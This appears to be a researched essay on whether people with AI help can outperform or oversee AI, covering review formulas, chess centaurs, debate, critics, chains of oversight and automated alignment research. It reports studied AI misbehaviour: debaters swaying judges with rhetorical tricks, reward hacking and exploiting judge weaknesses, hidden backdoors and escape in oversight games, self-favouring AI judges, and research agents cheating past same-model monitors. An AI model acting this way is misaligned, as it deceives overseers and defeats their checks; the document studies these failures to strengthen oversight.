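It makes sense to measure augmentation where AI can't work alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons. But augmentation is poor evidence that people with AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone. For instance, the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's employees reported to METR compares employees with and without AI, so it is a claim about augmentation.

### When a reviewer improves the answers

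In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Let a be the probability that the AI's answer is right. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors, but also spoils a share f of its right answers by changing them. The team's accuracy is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first term is the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second is the errors she corrects. The team does better than the AI if she corrects more than she spoils, so (1 − a)d must be greater than af. Rearranging gives

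a < d / (d + f)

A reviewer who corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers improves the results only if the AI's accuracy is below 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the AI gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, she corrects 80 of its 200 errors and spoils 40 right answers, which raises the total to 840. If a better AI gets 980 right, she corrects 8 of its 20 errors and spoils 49 right answers, which lowers the total to 939. She is just as skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

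To help an AI that is 80% accurate, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is 98% accurate, she must be more than 49 times as likely. She could manage this by intervening less. A reviewer who corrects only 15% of errors but spoils 0.2% of right answers can help an AI that is up to nearly 99% accurate. With the 98% accurate AI, she would raise the number of right answers out of 1,000 from 980 to 981.

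The formula treats d and f as fixed, but d may fall as an AI improves, because the errors that remain are probably the hard ones. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. The reviewer who corrects 8 answers and spoils 49 is still worth having if each error she corrects would have done more than about six times as much harm as each one she introduces. Finally, the formula compares the team only with the AI. For synergy, the team must also beat the person alone, which is the harder test when the person is better than the AI.

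### How people stopped helping in chess

Chess has an unusually long record of human-AI teams. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a year later Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In a later variant called freestyle chess, teams could use any help they liked.

The best-known freestyle tournament took place online in June 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Two American amateurs then beat a team led by a grandmaster in the final. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle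 Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four chess programs, and some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above them. Kasparov later attributed their success to their skill in guiding the computers' analysis.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of simulated chess teams, describes the freestyle teams of 2005–2008 as better than both the best humans and the best machines, which would be synergy. The quality of the teams' moves supports this less strongly. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a chess program released in 2013 to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers alone from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as the program, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. People probably helped in those years, but by less than the story of the two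 amateurs suggests.

No single date marks the end of this period. In 2017 a program playing alone won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best human-machine team came third. People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a new move that he had found himself and confirmed by computer. Programs had missed the move because at first it seems to lose a piece.

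By 2023, when Edwards wrote about winning the world correspondence championship, strong events were regularly ending without a single win. He needed only two more wins than losses to take the title, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. If the human members still added much, the better ones should win more often, although so many draws might just mean that all the teams now play almost perfectly.

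People had also contributed by choosing between programs that recommended different moves. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too. Researchers combined up to ten chess systems, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero, the system they started from.

A weaker partner can help a team only if someone can tell when its choice is better. *Modeling the Centaur* paired Leela, a very strong chess program, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. In principle, a team that picked the right partner's move in each position could do much better. But a chess expert could identify only a small part of the positions where each program had the advantage. In the formula, d depends on recognising the AI's errors as well as knowing better answers.

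The writer Gwern, quoted in the LessWrong post *Gwern about centaurs*, concluded from games such as chess that any useful combination of human and machine will last at most ten years before people become a liability. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human work, has a limited set of moves and no hidden information. Gwern replied that enthusiasts had happily generalised from chess while the teams were winning. That is a fair complaint about the enthusiasts, but it doesn't answer the objection. A person who knows something the AI hasn't been told can keep correcting its errors for as long as that remains true, and nobody has such knowledge in chess. Edwards's win also came twenty years after Deep Blue's, so ten years may be too short even in chess, at least for players with plenty of time.

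### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare studies that used different scoring, they reported results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
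|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

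On average there was augmentation but no synergy: teams did better than people alone, but not better than the stronger partner alone. Teams tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One experiment found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

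The reviewer formula implies that the bird sorters must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. The people judging reviews must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust themselves.

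Showing people the AI's confidence in its answer, or an explanation of the answer, made no significant difference. Dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better might help more, but only three of the experiments assigned such parts in advance. The results also varied enormously between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular team. The experiments leave out jobs that neither partner could do without the other, because they required each partner to be able to do the task alone.

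Most of those experiments used AI that classifies or predicts, rather than generative AI such as chatbots. In October 2026 the same group published an automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which found much the same pattern. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. They did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) across the 171 results that included the AI working alone. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap. More than nine in ten of the results didn't include the AI working alone, so they can't be used to judge whether the people contributed anything. Most trials of forecasters with AI have also left out the AI working alone.

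*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial of medical diagnosis that also tested the AI alone. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial therefore showed neither clear augmentation nor synergy. The doctors with GPT-4 relied on it too little, since they would have scored far better by submitting its answers.

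*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found the opposite when the task was deciding how much stock to order. In every condition, an ordinary ordering algorithm made a recommendation. The recommendation went to a person in the first condition, to a language model in the second, and in the third to a language model whose output then went to a person. Across three scenarios with identical demand, the human-AI teams in the third condition scored 0.534 on average, while the better of the other two conditions scored 0.484. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (one-sided p = 0.0001).

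This is synergy of about 10%, and it shows that people can still improve on a language model's work. But it is an average over participants, so some may have made the model's orders worse. The participants counted as "people alone" also had the algorithm. A company deciding whether to keep its buyers would need to repeat the test with its own staff and products and the AI it would use, because a newer model could be good enough that the buyers no longer help.

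### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It lowers d, because a reviewer can't correct an error she hasn't looked for. Accurate AI probably encourages it, because someone who checks an AI that is 98% accurate finds nothing wrong 49 times out of 50 and has less reason each week to look closely at the next answer.

The effect on the team depends on what happens to f. If the reviewer from the earlier example checks only every fourth answer and accepts the rest, d and f both fall to a quarter of their former values. Her limit is still 0.89, but she helps or harms the team less. If she instead misses most errors but still changes as many right answers as before, perhaps because she only corrects wording that looks odd to her, her limit falls to 0.67.

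| Reviewer | d | f | Right out of 1,000, if the AI alone gets 800 | Right out of 1,000, if the AI alone gets 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 0.40 | 0.05 | 840 | 939 |
| Checks every fourth answer | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 810 | 970 |
| Overlooks most errors, still changes right answers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 780 | 933 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 800 | 980 |

With the stronger AI, the reviewer who accepts everything gets the best result in the table. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to discourage her. But she gives no protection if the AI gets worse or someone tampers with it, and the company may still be telling customers that a person reviews every answer.

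Teams can reduce the bias by having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that teams of scientists and AI decide in advance when to collect independent judgements, when to accept an AI recommendation automatically, when a person must review it, and when a physical experiment should settle a disagreement.

Adding reviewers helps only if they check separately. If seven people each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, all seven will miss it about 3% of the time. But if each assumes that somebody else has checked, seven reviewers may catch no more errors than one would.

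Seven people approved a Starbucks Korea advertising campaign in May 2026 that promoted a range of tumblers with a "Tank Day" on 18 May. That date is the anniversary of the Gwangju uprising, in which South Korea's military government sent troops and tanks against pro-democracy protesters and killed hundreds. After a public outcry and a boycott, the operator, Shinsegae, dismissed the head of Starbucks Korea. *Tollé autour d'une pub Starbucks en Corée du Sud* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama, quotes a Shinsegae executive as saying that the staff had asked an AI for suggestions and never thought of the anniversary. Some of the approvers had signed without opening the attachment, and the company had skipped the legal review to save time.

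The approval process had another flaw. Inside Retail's *One week later, the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing* reports that staff added a slogan on 8 May, ten days before the launch, without telling senior management. An approver who had read the original proposal carefully would still have missed it. The slogan recalled a notorious police lie about a student's death under torture in 1987.

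The case is good evidence that a long chain of approval can check very little, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Shinsegae did not say whether the AI had proposed "Tank Day", and the approvers who didn't open the attachment were trusting their colleagues, not a machine. Reuters' *Starbucks sees sharp drop in Korea sales* (2026) doesn't mention AI, and reports the company's explanation that a team focused on sales was handling many promotions every week. AI could make that problem worse by letting a small team produce more campaigns than its managers have time to read.

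The failure also doesn't show that the approvers lacked the skill to help. Most South Korean adults know what happened in Gwangju, and one careful look at the name and the date would probably have been enough to catch the problem.

### Skill and authority

Suppose an AI system decides how much water to release from a reservoir, and the engineer in charge can no longer improve on its decisions. When she overrides it, the result is usually worse. But she may still have the authority to decide what the reservoir is for, including how much flood risk to accept in spring to have water for farms in summer, and to stop the system if it fails to serve that purpose.

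The AI can't take over that decision just by being better at releasing water, because its accuracy is measured against a goal that somebody has to choose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control to include setting the goal, so people may still have control even if a test finds that they add no skill. They may also have lost it even if a person's name is still on the approval form.

The engineer has real authority only if she can change the goal after the system has started. If the farmers switch to crops that need less water, she must be able to give flood safety more weight, and the system must act on the new instruction.

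She also needs a source of information other than the system. If the system reads the gauges, summarises them and recommends what to do, she will see a problem only if the system reports it. A separate gauge downstream would let her notice rising water herself. The information also has to arrive early enough for her to act. If the gates take three hours to close and the warning comes two hours before the flood, she can't close them in time, even though she has the right to.

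The engineer's stop switch has to work whatever the system does, and she needs a way to manage the water afterwards. If stopping the system would leave the town without water within a day, she will hardly ever dare to do it. A simple manual rule for releasing water may waste some of it, but it gives her a workable fallback. She will also learn to let the system run if she has to justify every stop to a manager but never has to justify leaving it on.

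Stopping the system requires less skill than correcting it. The engineer only has to see that the water has passed a level she set beforehand, which is easier than working out how much to release. If she steps in only at that level, she will rarely spoil a good decision, so her f can stay close to zero even though the AI is much better at the job. This works for failures that show on a gauge. If the system were slowly weakening the dam in a way that only a better engineer could detect, she would need help to find out, possibly from another AI.

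## Testing whether people with AI help can check a stronger AI

The engineer at the reservoir can ask a second AI to look for damage that she can't see, but it helps her only if she can tell when it is wrong. It may miss the same damage as the first system, or raise so many false alarms that she stops reading them.

The same goes for humanity as a whole. AI counts on the human side only to the extent that people can check it, so this test determines how much AI to count on that side.

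AI-assisted oversight means people using AI to check the work or conduct of other AI. Researchers call it scalable oversight when the system being checked is stronger than the people checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a demanding standard for scalable oversight. People using an oversight method should be right more often than people who simply accept whatever the stronger system says, even as the problems get harder and the systems more capable.

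### Is checking easier than doing?

Every method of AI-assisted oversight relies on work being easier to check than to do, which it often is. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer is easy.

Most safety checks have to show that something is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present. A critic can show that a program has a fault by finding one input that makes it fail, but showing that it has no fault requires understanding the whole program or testing every possible input.

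AI checkers also struggle with work that is beyond them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to detect when a solution to a science problem reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the analysis the problem was meant to test. The judges tended to miss the shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. A checker may not need to match the system it checks, but it seems to need some grasp of the problem.

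### Asking the system itself

The simplest kind of help is a conversation with the AI whose answer is in doubt. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on questions that were hard for ordinary people but had known answers, so the researchers could mark the results. People who talked to an unreliable language model did better than either the model or people alone, a synergy that most human-AI teams fail to achieve.

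Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longest about the hardest questions, so this doesn't show that cross-examining the model did harm. But the result is consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as people know things the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

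Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own. For the first, they recruited 192 people and chose questions that needed specialist knowledge, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall, presumably because it also led some of them to doubt correct answers. In the second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching the internet, and afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

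### Critics that point out faults

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. Suppose a strong system writes a program for a bank, and the critic reports that the program pays out money if a customer enters a negative amount. An employee can check this report by entering a negative amount, without having to find the fault herself, and then decide whether to accept the program.

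This works if the critic finds and reports the faults that matter without raising too many false alarms, and if a person can confirm a fault more easily than she could have found it. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 changes to its software, of which 100 are dangerous. The critic flags 90 of the dangerous changes and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which makes 585 warnings. The employee inspects 585 changes instead of 10,000, but only about 15% of them are dangerous, and she never looks at the ten dangerous changes that the critic missed.

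In 2024 OpenAI published tests of an AI critic for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this and earlier research, and reports that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, although critics sometimes describe problems that don't exist. It also cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise. Critics and the systems they check may therefore improve together without either gaining on the other.

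Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles, and compared the results with those of a judge that saw only the first AI's solution and argument.

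In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. Those critics were hardly better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked solutions much less themselves when they had a critic, treating its opinion as evidence in itself.

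Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI systems. Still, the result suggests that before relying on a critic, we should measure whether it recognises faults better than the person it advises and whether that person checks what it reports. People may also fail to check, because of automation bias. The study also found that letting the two sides reply to each other was not measurably better than a single critique, so a single critique may be enough.

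### Debate before a judge

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Suppose one system claims that a dam is safe and the other claims that it isn't. The engineer judging the debate couldn't review the full analysis, which runs to thousands of pages. The opposing system looks for the weakest point in the analysis and objects that it assumes stronger concrete than the dam contains. The first system has to answer that objection. If they still disagree, they narrow the dispute to a question the engineer can settle herself, such as the result of one laboratory test.

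The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, and that the two systems oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge. The dispute also has to end in a check that the judge can do. But an argument can be so long and tangled that neither debater can point to the step where it goes wrong. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate protect against dishonest debaters while requiring only a few human judgements, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may carry out a check incorrectly.

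Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they hadn't fully read. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit came from quoting the relevant passages. A large 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. It found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

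Consultancy is also easy to beat. Researchers usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, one of the 2024 studies found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

Newer trials have again used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before reading a debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a false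 belief about the general topic.

In the basic debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it didn't really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is unlikely to be chance, but tossing a coin would also have raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages imply that the debate experiment had about 92 judges, which is too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than a coin toss.

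In the same study, five commercial models that Carro and colleagues chose as weaker than the debaters answered the same questions without a debate and were right 85–93% of the time. On these questions, people who read a debate would have been right much more often if they had asked one of these models instead, though they would have had to trust its answer. Debate did not reliably help the AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and a small Google model's fell from 72% to 48%.

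Two results suggest ways to make human judges more accurate. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Keeping only the judgements that people made with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but little more than a quarter of the judgements met that threshold. An institution could act on the confident judgements and investigate the rest in some other way.

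*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can win a debate. AI systems held 68 debates about who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, and each of 369 people judged one debate. In most debates, one side used a trick, such as professional jargon, a logical fallacy or a longer speech. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of the judges could identify which side had used a trick.

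Liu and colleagues first tested the manipulated debates on six AI judges and kept only those that changed at least one verdict. The 8.6 points therefore apply to tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, not to rhetoric in general. But training AI systems to win debates would select for effective tricks in much the same way.

The judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%, against 41%). But the speaking order never changed within a story, so the gap may only mean that two of the four stories were harder. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges' attention to such evidence might therefore help, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

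Developers can also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper provided the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) than ordinary training on AI feedback. They add that in another 2026 experiment, debate training made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

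### Chains of checked systems

The third method tries to avoid large gaps in ability between the checker and the AI being checked. People first check an AI only slightly stronger than they are. Once they trust it, they use it to check a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next. After enough steps, people would have a trustworthy assistant far more capable than themselves.

Relying on a chain of checks means assuming that every checker is good enough to check the next system, and that a system which passes will then check the next one honestly. If a faulty system passes, it will be used to check its successor.

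Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent that is usually stronger. They measured ability in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of oversight steps for each game.

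| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI at a fictional company from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

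How much extra ability helps the overseer or the model being overseen depends on the task. In Debate, stronger models were better judges, but they were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger models more often produced a hidden malfunction that worked, although their working malfunctions were no harder to detect.

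These estimates don't measure how well people would do, since no people played. The opponents were following instructions to play a part, and the models are from early 2025. The main lesson is that a weaker checker's chances of success can fall to about one in ten even when the gap between it and the stronger AI is not especially large.

Every step in a chain has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success. Suppose each handover succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that the chain is still sound falls to 81% after two handovers and 59% after five. For a chain of five handovers to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

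A chain with a 59% chance of success is still much better than checking the strongest system directly if people would succeed at that only 10% of the time. Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail, so there is a best number of steps. Engels and colleagues calculate that this number is often one in games that favour the system being checked.

Developers would also have to repeat the process as they built new systems. If each attempt fails with probability p, failure is permanent, and the attempts come at intervals of length τ, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

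t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one attempt a year and a 5% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 13 and a half years. Halving the interval between attempts halves this time. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure per attempt stays the same, although it might fall as methods improve or rise as the systems get stronger.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

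How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two checkers miss different faults. Suppose a person misses 20% of faults and an AI misses 10%, and someone acts on every fault that either of them finds. Out of 1,000 faults, the AI misses 100. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, she also misses 20% of those 100, so both miss 20 faults, or 2% of the total.

| Share of the AI's 100 misses that the person also misses | Faults out of 1,000 that both miss |
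|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 20 (2%) |
| 50% | 50 (5%) |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 100 (10%) |

With complete overlap, the team misses 10% of the faults, the same as the AI alone, and the person's check adds nothing. Her overall miss rate is 20% in every row, so it can't show how much she contributes. Her contribution has to be measured by how many of the faults the AI missed she catches. The overlap grows if she looks less carefully after the AI reports no fault.

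A chain of handovers succeeds more often when its failures coincide. If each of five handovers works 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 59% of the time when failures are independent, but 90% of the time when a single weakness causes them all. A team of checkers, by contrast, does worse when its members' errors coincide, because it needs only one of them to notice a fault.

AI models do make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend a measure that corrects for agreement by chance,

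k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate should agree in this sense on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The version that Goel and colleagues use also takes into account whether the two models choose the same wrong answer, and how confident they are in it.

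Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark models' answers to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but a weaker relationship remained after accounting for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a rival. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model was 41% accurate and the rival 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so the problem may grow as people rely more on AI checkers.

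Adding more AI judges has therefore helped little in some tests. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. If three judges of that accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that Jev, a cheaper alternative to large language models for judging, had confidently got wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three large language models matched Jev's wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may have been mistaken, but probably not enough to explain such close agreement.

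Mixing different models can help. When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% if the judges came from several model families and had different personas, but fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, if all seven were copies of one model. People differ from AI models more than the models differ from each other, so they may catch different mistakes. If they do catch mistakes that the AI misses, that would be a reason to keep human checkers even if they are less accurate than the AI.

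### AI systems that do safety research

These methods are still mostly experimental. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against other forms of oversight for deployed AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do some AI safety research.

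*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes automated alignment researchers developed at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Each is an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and tries to correct one kind of bad behaviour in a small AI model. The study covered ten kinds, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

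For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

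This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150.

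People checked the agents mainly by deciding what to measure. They chose the ten failures and the tests, and a separate program scored each trained model on questions hidden from the agents. AI did most of the remaining checking. Before a method could run, one monitor read its code to see whether it broke the rules, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a monitor searched the records for cheating and flagged about 2.4% of them.

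The monitor that approved the code and the reviewer that later confirmed suspected cheating were both Opus 4.8, the same model as the researcher. One would expect errors to overlap most when the models are the same. If Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise some trick as cheating, another copy of it probably won't either, so the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the model could recognise. The search also used the agents' written reasoning, so it would catch less if future models revealed less of how they reach their decisions. The hidden tests are a more independent check, though AI judges scored some of them.

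Chen and colleagues also tried one step of a real chain. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general index). After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. So a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one when the gap is small and the failures are known. The experiment does not measure how often such a step would succeed, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

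The agents could work largely on their own because researchers already had tests for the failures the agents were correcting. Much alignment research has no such test, such as judging whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating this kind of research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. The results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release the next model, wrongly believing they had made it safe.

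Developers could estimate how often their checkers miss errors by planting some in research and counting how many the checkers find. This would give a miss rate for people, for AI and for both together, and show how often people and AI miss the same errors. But developers can only plant errors they can think of, and the real ones may be harder to find.

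## Testing whether AI help has become dependence

A miss rate measured this year may be wrong next year even if the AI stays the same, because the people who check its work may have changed. Someone who always reviews code with AI help gets little practice at reviewing it alone. If her skill fades, she will catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses, and this may not show in the team's results while the AI works well.

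People can rely on something without depending on it. A hospital relies on mains electricity, but its staff notice at once when the power fails, and it has a generator. Three questions help tell whether reliance on an AI system has become dependence.

1. Can people still judge whether its work is good?
2. Can they switch it off or replace it at a cost they could bear?
3. Do they still set the goals it works towards?

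People have become dependent on an AI system when they can no longer judge its work, or can no longer replace it or stop using it without intolerable harm. If they have also stopped setting the goals, they have lost control as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it, even if the results are good. Testing for dependence means checking again, after years of use, whether the system still meets the conditions for counting it on the human side. A system that met them when people adopted it can fail them later even if it hasn't changed.

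People who have the skill to judge a system may still lack the information they need. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use. On independent data, it scored 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Doctors can see when a prediction contradicts the patient in front of them, but routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed overall.

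### The withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures how people or institutions perform after they lose the AI they relied on. Suppose translators score 90 out of 100 with AI and 60 after losing it. Much of the 90 may have been the AI's work, so the 30-point drop doesn't show that AI harmed them. To measure harm, we need to compare their 60 with the scores of similar translators who never had the AI. If those translators score 70, using AI has lowered unaided performance by 10 points, but if they also score 60, it hasn't lowered it.

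The translators' own scores from before they had AI are a weaker standard, because the translators may since have gained experience, grown tired or received harder texts. Randomly assigning people to the two groups deals with most of these problems.

A low score can also have several causes. People may have lost the skill, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* calls deskilling and attributes to reduced independent practice. They may never have learned it, because AI did the work while they were supposed to be learning. Or they may still have the skill but not make the effort to use it.

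*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised withdrawal tests with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had a GPT-5-based assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for people who never had it. They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

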